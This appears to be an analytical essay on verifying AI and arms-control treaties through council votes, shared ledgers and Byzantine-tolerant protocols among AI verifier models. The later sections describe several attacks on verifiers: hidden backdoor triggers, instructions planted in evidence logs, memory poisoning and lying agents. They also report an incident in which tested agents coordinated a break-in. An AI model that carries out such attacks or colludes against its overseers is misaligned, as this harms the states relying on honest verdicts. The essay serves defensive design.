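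One proposal is that states could use their secret information to direct inspectors to suspicious sites without explaining how they identified the sites. The inspectors could then collect evidence that everyone can examine, and the members would learn over time whose tips to believe.

### Council votes as thresholds

Treaty councils usually vote in one room, where every delegate hears the same votes. A state cannot vote "yes" to one delegate and "no" to another, so a council does not need a protocol to agree on the count. But a state may still vote against the evidence, either because it is lying or because it is mistaken, and such false votes can change the result. As with the verdicts of several verifiers, the number of votes required determines how many false "yes" votes and how many false "no" votes the council can tolerate.

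Under Article IV of the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for an on-site inspection, and the council has 96 hours to decide. Twenty-nine false votes are therefore too few to approve an unjustified inspection. A justified one can still be approved if 21 members falsely vote against it or abstain, because the other 30 votes are enough. The rule has not been used because the treaty has not entered into force.

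Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if one member requests a "challenge inspection" of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so 30 false votes cannot stop a justified inspection. But if 11 members vote falsely or don't vote, the council cannot stop an abusive one. The convention excludes the requesting state and the inspected state from the vote, so if both are on the council, nine such members are enough.

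Negotiators call the test-ban rule a "green light" procedure and the chemical weapons rule a "red light" procedure. If the council cannot decide, the inspection does not happen under the test-ban treaty, which protects the suspected state. Under the chemical weapons rule it goes ahead, which favors the state that asked for it. A state that wants to avoid an inspection therefore gains nothing by staying silent under a red-light rule, so such a rule is one way to deal with a state that prefers no verdict.

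The test-ban treaty uses both procedures. The council receives a progress report within 25 days of approving an inspection, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members (26 of 51) vote to stop it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find, by a simple majority of members present and voting, that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If all 35 vote, a finding needs 18 votes, so 17 false votes can neither produce a false finding nor block a true one if the other 18 members vote correctly. Abstentions reduce these numbers.

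On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 members abstaining and two not voting. With 22 members voting, the finding needed 12 votes, so 11 false votes could not have produced a finding against a compliant state, and 10 could not have blocked one against a violator. The finding would have passed by 19 to 14 even if all 11 abstainers had voted against it. But the Board was acting on the agency's own reports, not on 22 separate investigations, so an error in those reports could have misled many members at once.

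| Decision | Votes cast | What decides it | False votes that cannot cause wrongful action | False votes that cannot prevent justified action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban: start an inspection | 51 | 30 to approve | 29 | 21 |
| Test ban: continue an inspection | 51 | 26 to stop | 25 | 25 |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | 41 | 31 to stop | 10 | 30 |
| IAEA Board finding, everyone voting | 35 | 18 to approve | 17 | 17 |
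| IAEA Board finding, June 2025 | 22 | 12 to approve | 11 | 10 |

The first three rows concern inspections, which gather more evidence, so a wrong decision to inspect does less harm than a wrong finding of guilt. This may justify letting a minority start an inspection.

States may also vote in blocs. The test-ban treaty divides its council's seats among six regions: Africa (10); North America and Western Europe (10); Latin America and the Caribbean (9); South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East (8); Eastern Europe (7); and the Middle East and South Asia (7). If each region voted as a bloc, any three could prevent an inspection, because even the smallest three have 22 seats, but no three could force one, because the largest three have only 29.

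A finding of non-compliance may lead to no action. The IAEA Board reports such findings to the UN Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine of 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it, even when a response is justified. The Board reported North Korea in 2003. About two years later, Ifft wrote that neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly had taken any action.

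### Treaties between two states

The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as START, did not use voting. With two parties, any rule for resolving a split vote favours one of them.

These treaties instead set up commissions in which the parties discussed compliance in secret, and each party judged the other's compliance. Ifft considers the commissions generally effective. The START commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. He also notes that inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a judgement might need information unavailable on site. This kept the inspectors' report of the facts separate from the verdict.

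The system has no way to settle a serious disagreement. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. No outside body had the power to decide who was right, so each side kept its own finding, as in the two-state case. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Shared ledgers

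Since about 2017, researchers have proposed blockchains, or shared ledgers, for treaty records. Each member stores a copy of the same list of entries, and each block of entries includes a short fingerprint of the previous block. Anyone with a copy can then tell if someone has changed an old entry. Members use a consensus procedure to choose which new entries to add, and that procedure determines whether the ledger still works if a member is dishonest.

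Nuclear material accounting is an obvious use for distributed ledgers because several organisations keep separate records of the same shipments. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard (2021), in *Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, report that the IAEA's software matches 95% of the reports for shipments within a country but only 25% for those between countries. Staff have to match the rest by hand, and about 3,000 to 4,000 records remained unmatched each quarter in 2014.

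In March 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center in Washington and the University of New South Wales launched SLAFKA, a prototype based on Finland's national records. It has six fictional participants: two power companies, an underground waste repository, and national, regional and international regulators. When one operator ships material to another, the recipient can confirm that it arrived but cannot change the description, so the two records match. Finland particularly needs reliable records because inspectors cannot check spent fuel once it is more than 400 metres underground.

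SLAFKA runs on Hyperledger Fabric, a system for ledgers with a fixed membership. In 2020, Fabric's built-in components for ordering entries could tolerate nodes that crashed but not nodes that sent false messages. A version that tolerates Byzantine faults arrived only in 2024. According to the Stimson Center's report, the project had no security requirements because its purpose was to show users how a ledger would work. It also did not use Fabric's endorsement policies, which can require several members to approve an entry.

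A Byzantine fault-tolerant version with the same six participants could tolerate one liar. But all three operators are in one country, and a government that wanted to hide material might be able to control them as well as its national regulator. Four of the six participants could then lie together, and the system would have only three independent participants, too few to tolerate even one liar without reliable deadlines.

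*Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019) describes a ledger that Sandia built to track steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. About 100,000 cylinders are in use worldwide, and it may take several weeks to notice that one is missing. Sandia simulated shipments among 11 facilities. The reported run used 20,000 cylinder numbers and 75,000 shipping and receiving events, about six months of real traffic, though the abstract gives 75,000 as the number of cylinders. The researchers concluded that the system could easily handle a full year's traffic.

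Sandia's ledger used proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for the right to add entries. Proof of work can tolerate liars if they control less than half the computing power and messages arrive promptly. It is a poor basis for a treaty with 11 facilities, since a state with a large data centre could easily outcompute the rest. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard say that ledgers with approved members cannot be taken over this way because they do not use proof of work, but Sandia's did.

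The trial tested the ledger's capacity but not its resistance to false reports. A central program gave each facility its events in turn and waited for confirmation before sending the next. The ledger's code, which the report includes, records whatever facility name a sender enters without checking it against the sender's account. A member could report, in another facility's name, that a stolen cylinder had arrived, and every copy of the ledger would contain the same false entry. An auditor could still trace the entry through the signature on the underlying transaction.

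In *The trust machine*, Burford (2020) considers ledgers for nuclear disarmament but proposes no specific design, so there is no fault model to assess. He writes that secretly changing stored data would require hacking every node (each member's computer) at the same time. That applies to old entries, which any member can check against its own copy. Adding a false new entry, or giving two members different ones, can take far fewer dishonest members, depending on the consensus procedure. Burford acknowledges that a ledger would not ensure that states' declarations were accurate or complete.

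One proposal is for states to declare their warhead numbers in encrypted form at the start of a disarmament process and reveal them later, when relations have improved. Fingerprints of the declarations, stored in a shared ledger, would show whether a state had changed its numbers. For a small group with reliable deadlines, signed broadcast of each fingerprint would give the same assurance without a ledger. Either way, inspectors would still have to count the warheads to find out whether the original declaration was true.

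## What changes when the verifiers are AI models?

Under the treaties described so far, human officials judged compliance. Suppose A, B and C each use an AI model instead, most likely a large language model, a program trained to read and write text. Whether the earlier bounds still apply depends on how much the states leave to the models.

In one design, ordinary software runs the protocol. Each state's model reads the evidence record and returns a verdict, which the software signs and sends to the other states before counting the votes. The protocol's proofs still apply because they do not depend on how a participant reached its verdict. If B's model finds a violation for a bad reason, A and C still record the verdict B sent. Each state may still lie, because a government can tamper with its own software.

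In the other design, the models exchange messages and settle the verdict among themselves. The proofs assume that an honest participant follows every step of the protocol, but a language model that has read the rules may still miscount votes or change a verdict that should be final. The 3f + 1 rule therefore shows that a working protocol exists for a large enough group, but not that the models will carry it out.

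### Software that counts the models' verdicts

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes the first design for AI systems in general. The design has 3f + 1 models vote on each critical decision through PBFT or a simpler procedure. The models should differ in design, hardware and training data so they do not all make the same mistake. The paper contains no experiments.

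In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, five modules steer a car. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The vote works as designed, but if the fifth module is right, the car hits someone. deVadoss and Artzt say that consensus assures a correct outcome as long as the majority is correct, but no protocol can check whether it is. They also suggest restarting or replacing a module that the others keep outvoting. In a treaty, this would let states whose verifiers share an error remove the one verifier that was right.

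Software can compare the models' answers only if they come from a fixed list, such as "violation", "no violation" and "inconclusive". Models also give reasons, each worded differently. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a protocol could certify that the reasons agree as well. Ten agents, up to two of them lying, judged whether evidence supported a claim and explained why. A second program turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The protocol certified a shared meaning if at least five explanations with the same verdict had lists that were close together.

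In small pilot tests, the honest explanations varied too widely for the check to work. The protocol allowed a distance of 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away. A dishonest agent could therefore cast the same vote as the honest agents and give false reasons that were no farther from the centre than some honest ones. Of the attacks designed to evade the check, 90% passed. A stricter output format cut the spread of honest explanations about twentyfold, which made the false reasons stand out. For a treaty, this suggests that verifiers should fill in a form with the site, the dates and the readings they rely on, instead of explaining their votes in free text.

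Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol. In one case, the eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". The two dishonest agents voted "supported", which tied the count at five to five, and the published tie-break rule favoured "supported". The protocol then certified the honest minority's verdict with five valid signatures. A treaty's tie-break rule would also be public, so a dishonest state could exploit it in the same way.

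Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this. It does not guarantee in general that the winning verdict was the most common one among honest agents, because liars may have cast up to f of its votes. That takes a lead of more than f votes. With two liars, requiring a lead of three reduced the share of 50 cases that the protocol decided from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when the liars could read the honest answers before voting.

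The paper proves that under settings strict enough to guarantee the honest verdict, the protocol decides exactly the same cases as a signed majority vote, so certifying the reasons does not make the verdicts any safer.

### Scores and confidence instead of votes

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) replaces the vote with scores. Some models write answers to a question, and others, the evaluators, score every answer from 0 to 100. Each evaluator combines the scores with a type of median and picks the answer with the highest result. The software broadcasts signed messages by known deadlines, so all honest evaluators work from the same scores. On 100 difficult exam questions, this method picked a correct answer 71 times. Simulated versions of two schemes that vote on one leader's answer were correct 64 and 50 times.

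The honest evaluators often disagreed with one another. For one correct answer, their scores ranged from 19 to 100. In a test with eight honest evaluators, the system resisted up to six liars who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. With seven liars it chose the bad answer, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered them. This was probably because the liars' scores were identical while the honest ones were scattered. The system used a type of median that combines several criteria at once, and it can settle on the identical group. If states score the strength of the evidence against A, taking an ordinary median of each criterion separately would keep the result within the honest range, as with the meter readings.

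Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim a much larger gain. They give more weight to confident models and report that a group of seven can work with six Byzantine members, far beyond the usual limit of two. But their "Byzantine" members were only weaker models that tried to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini. In the setup where every member could communicate with every other, 70% of the models' initial answers to the maths questions were right. That is about five of the seven members, so most of the "Byzantine" ones were answering correctly. The test also used only ten questions per subject, which they chose to separate strong models from weak ones.

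One rule adopts the answer with the highest average confidence, so a dishonest model could get its answer adopted by reporting 100% confidence. Another version estimates confidence from each model's internal activity. It reached the right answer on every question, even where the version using self-reported confidence did badly. But it requires access to every model's internal activity, which a rival would probably refuse, and a rival that agreed could supply false data.

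### Models that settle the verdict themselves

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested the second design on a simple task. Each model starts with a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposes a number, gives a reason, reads the others' proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the group vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest members then hold the same number and one of them started with it. The task gives members no reason to prefer one number over another.

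Without liars, an ordinary program could solve this in one round by having everyone adopt the lowest number, but the models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. The models were small open ones from the Qwen3 family. The version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the version with 8 billion.

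In runs with no liars, the larger model succeeded 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention liars and 59.1% when they said that liars might be present. Treaty verifiers would always have to allow for liars, so they would work under the less favourable instructions.

In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, adding even one liar to eight honest models sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely agreed on an invalid number, and most failures were timeouts, which would suit a state that prefers no verdict. The liars were weaker than the ones in the proofs because they had to send the same message to everyone. The experiments also tested only one strategy for the liars, so a better one might do more damage.

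*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a standard safeguard would help. Fifteen honest copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, played a similar number game alongside liars that pushed the numbers up or down. By the 3f + 1 rule, 15 honest participants can cope with up to seven liars. With six liars, the models never agreed in 30 trials, ten each with 10, 20 and 30 rounds. The safeguard is a filter, a few lines of code that sort the proposals and remove the highest and lowest few before the model sees them.

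| Liars added to 15 honest models | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials. The filter removed six proposals from each end in every case, so the states would not need to know the exact number of liars. It kept working even with more than seven liars, but only because these liars proposed extreme values and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that a liar who stayed within the range of honest proposals could evade it. Their test also counted agreement on any number as a success, even if no honest model had started with that number.

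The filter comes from an older algorithm for approximate agreement, which also specifies how to calculate the next proposal from the remaining numbers. The experiment left that calculation to the model. If the states trust code to do the filtering, they could let it do the calculation too, and the models would no longer have anything to negotiate.

### A stronger model without liars

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) included a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each game, 36 copies of one model had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds, and each copy could see only its neighbours' choices. Half would earn £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the other half the reverse. No copy earned anything unless all 36 agreed.

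Six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180, and its success depended on who could see whom:

| Network | Successes in 30 games, messages to neighbours | Successes in 30 games, no messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 | 28 |
| Mostly local links with some long ones | 30 | 23 |
| Nine groups of four, barely linked | 18 | 0 |

In the last network, all members of a group could agree on one colour while its neighbours had settled on the other. Blocs of allies that talk mainly among themselves could get stuck in the same way.

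The failures of small models therefore do not show that strong ones cannot agree. But the game had no liars, and every player gained from a deal. Thirty successes in 30 games are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and an adversary would look for the cases that fail. The experiments do not show how a group of strong models would handle a competent liar.

Jones and colleagues attribute the success of GPT-5.6 Sol partly to its readiness to follow the majority of its neighbours. This helps in a game where either colour will do, but a verifier that follows the majority adds no independent judgement. Models move towards what they read even without a negotiation. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how strongly five models shift an answer on a scale of 0 to 100 towards another number they see. The measure ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4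 Pro, and it hardly changed when the number had no stated source. If C announces its verdict first, it may sway the others without giving an argument.

The states can prevent this by fixing every verdict before revealing any. Each state first broadcasts a signed fingerprint of its verdict combined with a secret random number. Without the random number, anyone could compute the fingerprints of the few possible verdicts and see which one matched. Once all the fingerprints have arrived, each state reveals its verdict and number, and the others check them against its fingerprint. A state could still refuse to reveal its verdict after seeing the others, so the treaty would have to specify how to count a refusal.

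Free conversation also lets the models act together. Jones and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol because of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested used a message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents all came from one developer, and it is unknown whether verifiers from rival states would cooperate against their owners. They would have much less opportunity to do so if each could send only one word from a fixed list.

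### A verifier that gives different answers

Rerunning a deterministic program exposes a false output, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to the same question. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of whether models keep public promises in games, asked each model for the same decision five times. All five answers matched in 92.7% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 61.4% for GPT-5.

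Suppose C's model would return "violation" on A's record nine times out of ten. If C signs "no violation" and B's rerun returns "violation", B hasn't proved that C cheated, because an honest run could have produced C's answer. A dishonest C can exploit this by running the unmodified model until it returns "no violation", which takes ten attempts on average, and then signing that genuine output.

Taking the majority of five runs would reduce the chance of an unusual answer from 10% to about 0.9%, but C could repeat the whole set of five. To limit C to one permitted run, the states could jointly choose the model's random seed after they have fixed the evidence record.

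Even so, the outputs may not match exactly. Xu and colleagues ran the same text-encoding program on the same texts in two computing environments, and the results differed by less than one part in a million. That is close enough for most purposes, but fingerprints of the two results would be entirely different. The states should therefore compare verdicts rather than fingerprints of the full output, and run the model again after a single mismatch.

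Repeated mismatches can be strong evidence that a verifier is not honest. If an honest verifier differs from its rerun 10% of the time, the chance of ten or more mismatches in 20 cases is less than one in 100,000. But B can count them only if it can run C's model, which C may want to keep secret.

### Behaviour hidden in a rival's model

Access to the model would not be enough to rule out tampering, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its parameters the way a programmer can from code. C could train its verifier to judge every record correctly unless a certain meter number appears, and then to answer "no violation". Tests without that number would not reveal this behaviour. If the number has 12 digits, there are a trillion possibilities, so trying numbers at random would not help much. If the verifier cleared a guilty site, C could call it an honest mistake.

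*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes research on hidden triggers of this kind, including attacks that target particular neurons and survive safety training. It also argues that a safeguard in one layer of a system cannot detect an attack in another. Signatures and quorums check the messages between states, so they cannot show why a model reached its verdict.

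An honest government may also run a compromised model without knowing it. If state B builds its verifier from a public model that someone in state A has altered, B follows the protocol faithfully and still sends the verdict A wants. Several states that start from the same public model may share the flaw, just as states that buy chips from the same supplier may share a hardware flaw.

If software runs the protocol and keeps the signing key, a corrupted model can only cast a wrong vote, as with a back door in the analysis software. But if the models write and sign the messages themselves, a corrupted one can send conflicting messages to different recipients, so the states must count it among the f liars even if its government is honest.

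### Evidence that misleads several models at once

The evidence record may include text that A wrote, such as declarations, maintenance logs and explanations of unusual power use. A could hide an instruction in a log for any model that reads it to treat the March readings as calibration data. A human analyst would find this odd, but a model may obey it. The agreement protocol makes the attack worse by ensuring that every verifier receives the same text.

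Separately built models may react to that text in similar ways. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), researchers took 240 decisions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a game about forming conventions and gave the same histories to two models from other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94.2%. Guessing would have matched in about 10%. This is a reason not to assume that models from rival makers err independently, but it does not measure shared mistakes, since the game had no correct answers and the best choice may often have been obvious.

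The voting rule for mistaken verifiers assumes a limit on how many can be wrong about the same case, and A would choose the record to make more of them wrong than the limit allows. Comparing the verifiers' explanations would not help. Xu and colleagues tested whether their check on reasons defends against poisoned evidence and report that it does not.

One defence is to keep A's prose away from the models. If the record contains only numbers and fixed codes, A can still falsify a reading but can't include text meant to manipulate the verifier. Human analysts could read A's explanations separately. Keeping the models secret also makes them harder to attack, although A can practise on public models that may resemble them.

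The verifiers should also start each case with no memory of earlier ones. Chu describes how a single crafted document can corrupt an AI agent's memory and influence its work on an unrelated task weeks later. One attack planted false memories in 98.2% of attempts using only ordinary queries. A verifier that kept its memory between cases could read a harmless-looking declaration from A in one case and, as a result, misjudge a different data centre in the next, even though the second record contains nothing suspicious.

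## Which arrangements work for two, three, four or more states?

If ordinary software counts the verdicts, a joint verdict needs the same number of states whether people or AI models judge the evidence. We can therefore return to the dispute over A's data centre, starting with two states and then adding others. We assume that every state signs its messages and holds the others' correct public keys.

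### Two states

With only A and B, no vote can settle the dispute, because any tie-breaking rule favours one of them. B needs evidence it can check without trusting A, and A needs to provide it without revealing secrets.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that experts developed for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. Trained experts could check these measurements against objective standards. The paper argues that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm, and that research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. A cap on computation is easier to check than a ban on harmful models because it concerns chips, cables and electricity.

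Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a physical check based on how much data chips exchange. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that each group of 128 chips would send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second in a simple form of training, but only about 85 kilobytes a second when answering questions. Newer methods for training at distant sites might cut the training figure to about 13 megabytes a second. Limiting the links between groups to 125 kilobytes a second would still make training with those methods take about a hundred times as long.

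B's inspectors could check the links and leave cameras to watch them without seeing A's code. If they found a faster link, no vote would be needed, though A might still dispute who installed it. Scher and Thiergart offer these limits only as an illustration. The gap between training and answering is much narrower when a model's layers are split among the groups.

For checks that require access to A's software, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a small "trusted cluster" of computers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. B would supply and operate the computers, while A would control what information left the building. B could then rerun random parts of the training that A had declared and see whether the results matched. This arrangement suits two states well because B does not have to rely on A's computers and A can guard against leaks. But the result mainly convinces B.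 A could dispute a finding against it because it does not control the computers, and a third country would have only B's word.

### Three states

If C joins and deadlines hold, three states can tolerate one liar. B and C can outvote a guilty A, and A and C can outvote B if it invents a violation. They cannot also tolerate an honest mistake.

If there is no limit on how late messages can arrive, three states A, B and C cannot guarantee agreement when even one of them lies. With a quorum of two, C can lead A and B to opposite verdicts by telling them different things. A quorum of three prevents this, but it lets A block a verdict on its own conduct by withholding its vote. Three rivals that cannot enforce deadlines must therefore accept one of these weaknesses, add a fourth member or give up on a joint verdict.

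### Four, five and seven states

A fourth state removes that choice. Four states can tolerate one liar even if messages are late, and with a quorum of three, A would need one ally to block a decision.

A fifth state helps mainly if messages arrive by their deadlines. If messages may be late, five states still tolerate only one liar, and two silent states can still block a decision. Tolerating two liars then takes seven states.

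| States | Liars tolerated if deadlines hold | Liars tolerated if messages may be late | Quorum if messages may be late | Silent states needed to block it | Can tolerate one liar and one honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | only if deadlines hold |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | yes |

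The table assumes that every state is independent of the others and that the accused state takes part like any other member.

### The accused state's vote

A will presumably vote "no violation" on its own data centre whether or not it broke the cap, so its vote carries no information. Counting it can only raise the number of other states that must find a violation. Under a majority rule, A's vote makes no difference in a group of three, five or seven. With five states, three of the other four must find a violation whether or not A votes. In a group of four or six, excluding A lowers the number needed by one. With four states, all three of the others must find a violation if A votes, but two are enough if it does not.

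The lower requirement matters if A has an ally. If C always votes to protect A, the two of them can block a conviction whenever A is allowed to vote. If the treaty excludes A's vote, B and D can convict a guilty A despite C, and one false accuser still cannot convict an innocent A. Tolerating any two liars would normally take five states. Four are enough here because everyone knows in advance how A would vote, but four states cannot protect an innocent A from two false accusers.

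Three states cannot reliably judge whether one of them has committed a violation if another may lie. If A is accused, only B and C vote. If both must find a violation, an ally of A can block the finding, but if one is enough, a false accuser can convict A.

All of this assumes that deadlines hold and that the treaty excludes only A's vote. If messages may be late, removing A from the protocol can further reduce the number of liars the group can tolerate. Four states would become three, too few to tolerate any. Five would become four, which can still tolerate one. Seven would become six, which can tolerate one instead of two. In general, tolerating f liars after removing the accused takes 3f + 2 states.

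Four states can avoid this loss by letting A sign the record without counting its verdict. The quorum for the record remains three of four. B, C and D supply the verdicts. One of them may stay silent, so the states can count on only two verdicts, and the treaty would require two verdicts against A to find a violation. If A is innocent, one liar can supply only one such verdict. If A is guilty, A is the one liar, and B, C and D report correctly unless a verifier makes a mistake. A should not take a turn as leader in its own case.

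The accuser also has an interest in the result. If it is excluded along with the accused, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, C is the only judge among three states. Among four states, C and D remain as judges and could disagree. Keeping three judges requires at least five states.

### Neutral states

Suppose A and B are the only rivals and they invite neutral states to join. Adding one neutral state, D, makes a group of three, which can tolerate one liar if messages arrive on time. Adding a second, E, makes a group of four, which can tolerate one liar even if messages are late.

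The neutral states don't have to be honest, but no two of the four may lie at the same time. If D depends on A for its chips or its defence, A and D count as one participant, and the group is back to three. The same happens if D and E both buy their signing devices from the same company, even if neither has ties to A or B. A third neutral state, F, would allow for one such tie.

A neutral state would therefore need its own signing device, from a supplier that neither rival controls, and its own communication lines to the other members. It would also need enough trade and security of its own that a rival could not easily punish it for its vote. If it issues verdicts, it must also be able to read the evidence itself.

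Independence between verifiers may be the hardest condition to meet. Baker and colleagues note that outside verifiers lack the intelligence services of major powers, though major powers could share what they know. But if state D finds a violation only because state B's intelligence service reported it, B has in effect voted twice. Baker and colleagues also suggest that in a treaty between the United States and China, a country with weak intelligence services might trust each of the two to check the other. This could reassure that country, but it would not add an independent verdict.

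A national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to interview staff. Staff might speak more freely to such interviewers, but the office still answers to one government, so the two count as one participant.

The neutral states, D and E, could take a smaller role, only relaying messages and signing the evidence record, which would require no analysts. With A and B, they would make up the four participants needed to keep one consistent record even if one participant lies and messages arrive late. A and B would still have to judge the record themselves, so the neutral states would not provide a joint verdict.

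### Four designs

The states can combine their verifiers in at least four ways.

States could share a signed evidence record, judge it separately and issue no joint verdict. Each state then trusts its own verifier, and a lying state can mislead the others only through the evidence it supplies. However, states may disagree about the findings forever, in which case nothing triggers the joint halt to chip sales. Governments may still prefer this design because it does not bind them to another state's judgement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states may change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than in other policy areas, and will probably want a plausible way out. It also argues that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty.

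In a joint vote, honest states all end up with the same verdict. Each has to accept that the others might outvote it, so it must trust that few enough of them will lie or make mistakes.

The states could also build one program together, run it separately on the same record and compare the outputs, which leaves them little to vote on. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest testing AI models with a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would examine a rival's model and report only the result. They expect such tools to take one to four years to develop and warn that models capable enough for some tasks may not be trustworthy.

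The outputs must match exactly if the states want to compare them automatically. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons why the same model may give different outputs for the same input, and suggest a fix for each. Some fixes are simple, such as recording the random seeds, but arithmetic causes subtler problems. Suppose a chip can store only whole numbers from −128 to 127 and records anything larger as 127. Adding 50 to 127 gives 127, and subtracting 50 then gives 77. If the chip instead subtracts 50 from 50 first and adds the result to 127, it gets 127. Chips that add numbers in different orders can therefore disagree even when neither is faulty. Whole-number arithmetic that wraps around instead of stopping at the limit avoids this, because the order no longer matters. Baker and colleagues conclude that exact replication appears feasible, but they only outline these methods and report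 no test of them.

Exact replication does not protect against a flaw or back door in the program itself. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival could plant back doors in infrastructure that states develop together. They still consider verification one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on.

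They also describe a precedent for shared equipment. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed state may inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. For a common program, each state could likewise inspect the code and run it on its own machines. Baker and colleagues add that running a computation on devices from different suppliers could reveal a back door that only one supplier had installed. Neither check would reliably find a trigger hidden in an AI model.

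Who writes the program matters as well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States set up a national laboratory project to develop ways to verify AI treaties, with help from the chip designer NVIDIA. It suggests working with similar efforts elsewhere, such as one in Britain. Collaboration could speed up the research, but China would probably count Britain and the United States as one suspect group.

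The last design is a joint vote with a default, a result that applies if no quorum forms by a set date. The default prevents endless deadlock, but a state that prefers it can gain by staying silent.

| Design | What honest states get | What each state must trust | Smallest group if one state may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record, separate verdicts | The same evidence | Its own verifier | 2 if deadlines hold, 4 if not |
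| Joint vote | The same verdict, which is correct if enough verifiers are right | That few enough of the others lie or make mistakes | 3 if deadlines hold, 4 if not |
| Common program | The same verdict, and a way to expose false outputs | The program and the people who wrote it | 2 if deadlines hold, 4 if not |
| Joint vote with a default | A result by a fixed date | The same as for a joint vote, and the deadline | 3 if deadlines hold, none if not |

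Every design also relies on the sensors. With two states, each still acts on its own conclusion even with the shared record and the common program, because neither can force the other to accept its conclusion.

### Who gains from the default

Suppose four states need a quorum of three, so any two can prevent a quorum by withholding their votes. Each possible default, meaning the outcome that applies when there is no quorum, gives a different pair of states a reason to do so.

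| What happens if no quorum forms | Who gains by staying silent | What it costs an innocent A |
|---|---|---|
| "No violation" | A and an ally | Nothing |
| "Violation" | B and an ally | Its chip supply |
| An inspection | B and an ally, if they want access to the site | Inspectors on the site |
| A pause at the data centre | B and an ally, if they compete with A in AI | Lost computing time |
| Each state acts alone | Whichever side opposes joint action | Depends on what B does |

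If the default is "violation", B and its ally can stop chip sales to A by withholding their votes, without leaving false signed verdicts on record. If the default is "no violation", a guilty A and its ally can avoid a violation finding the same way. Defaulting to an inspection is a better compromise because it produces more evidence, and a guilty A gains little time by blocking the vote. B could still use the inspection to learn about A's site, so the treaty would need to limit what inspectors can see and take away.

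According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier with ambiguous findings could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, demand a pause at some data centres or impose partial penalties. A treaty could use the same steps as defaults, moving to the next one each time the states missed a deadline. A false accuser would then have to block several votes in a row before the accused state suffered serious harm, and a guilty state would face more pressure the longer it stalled.

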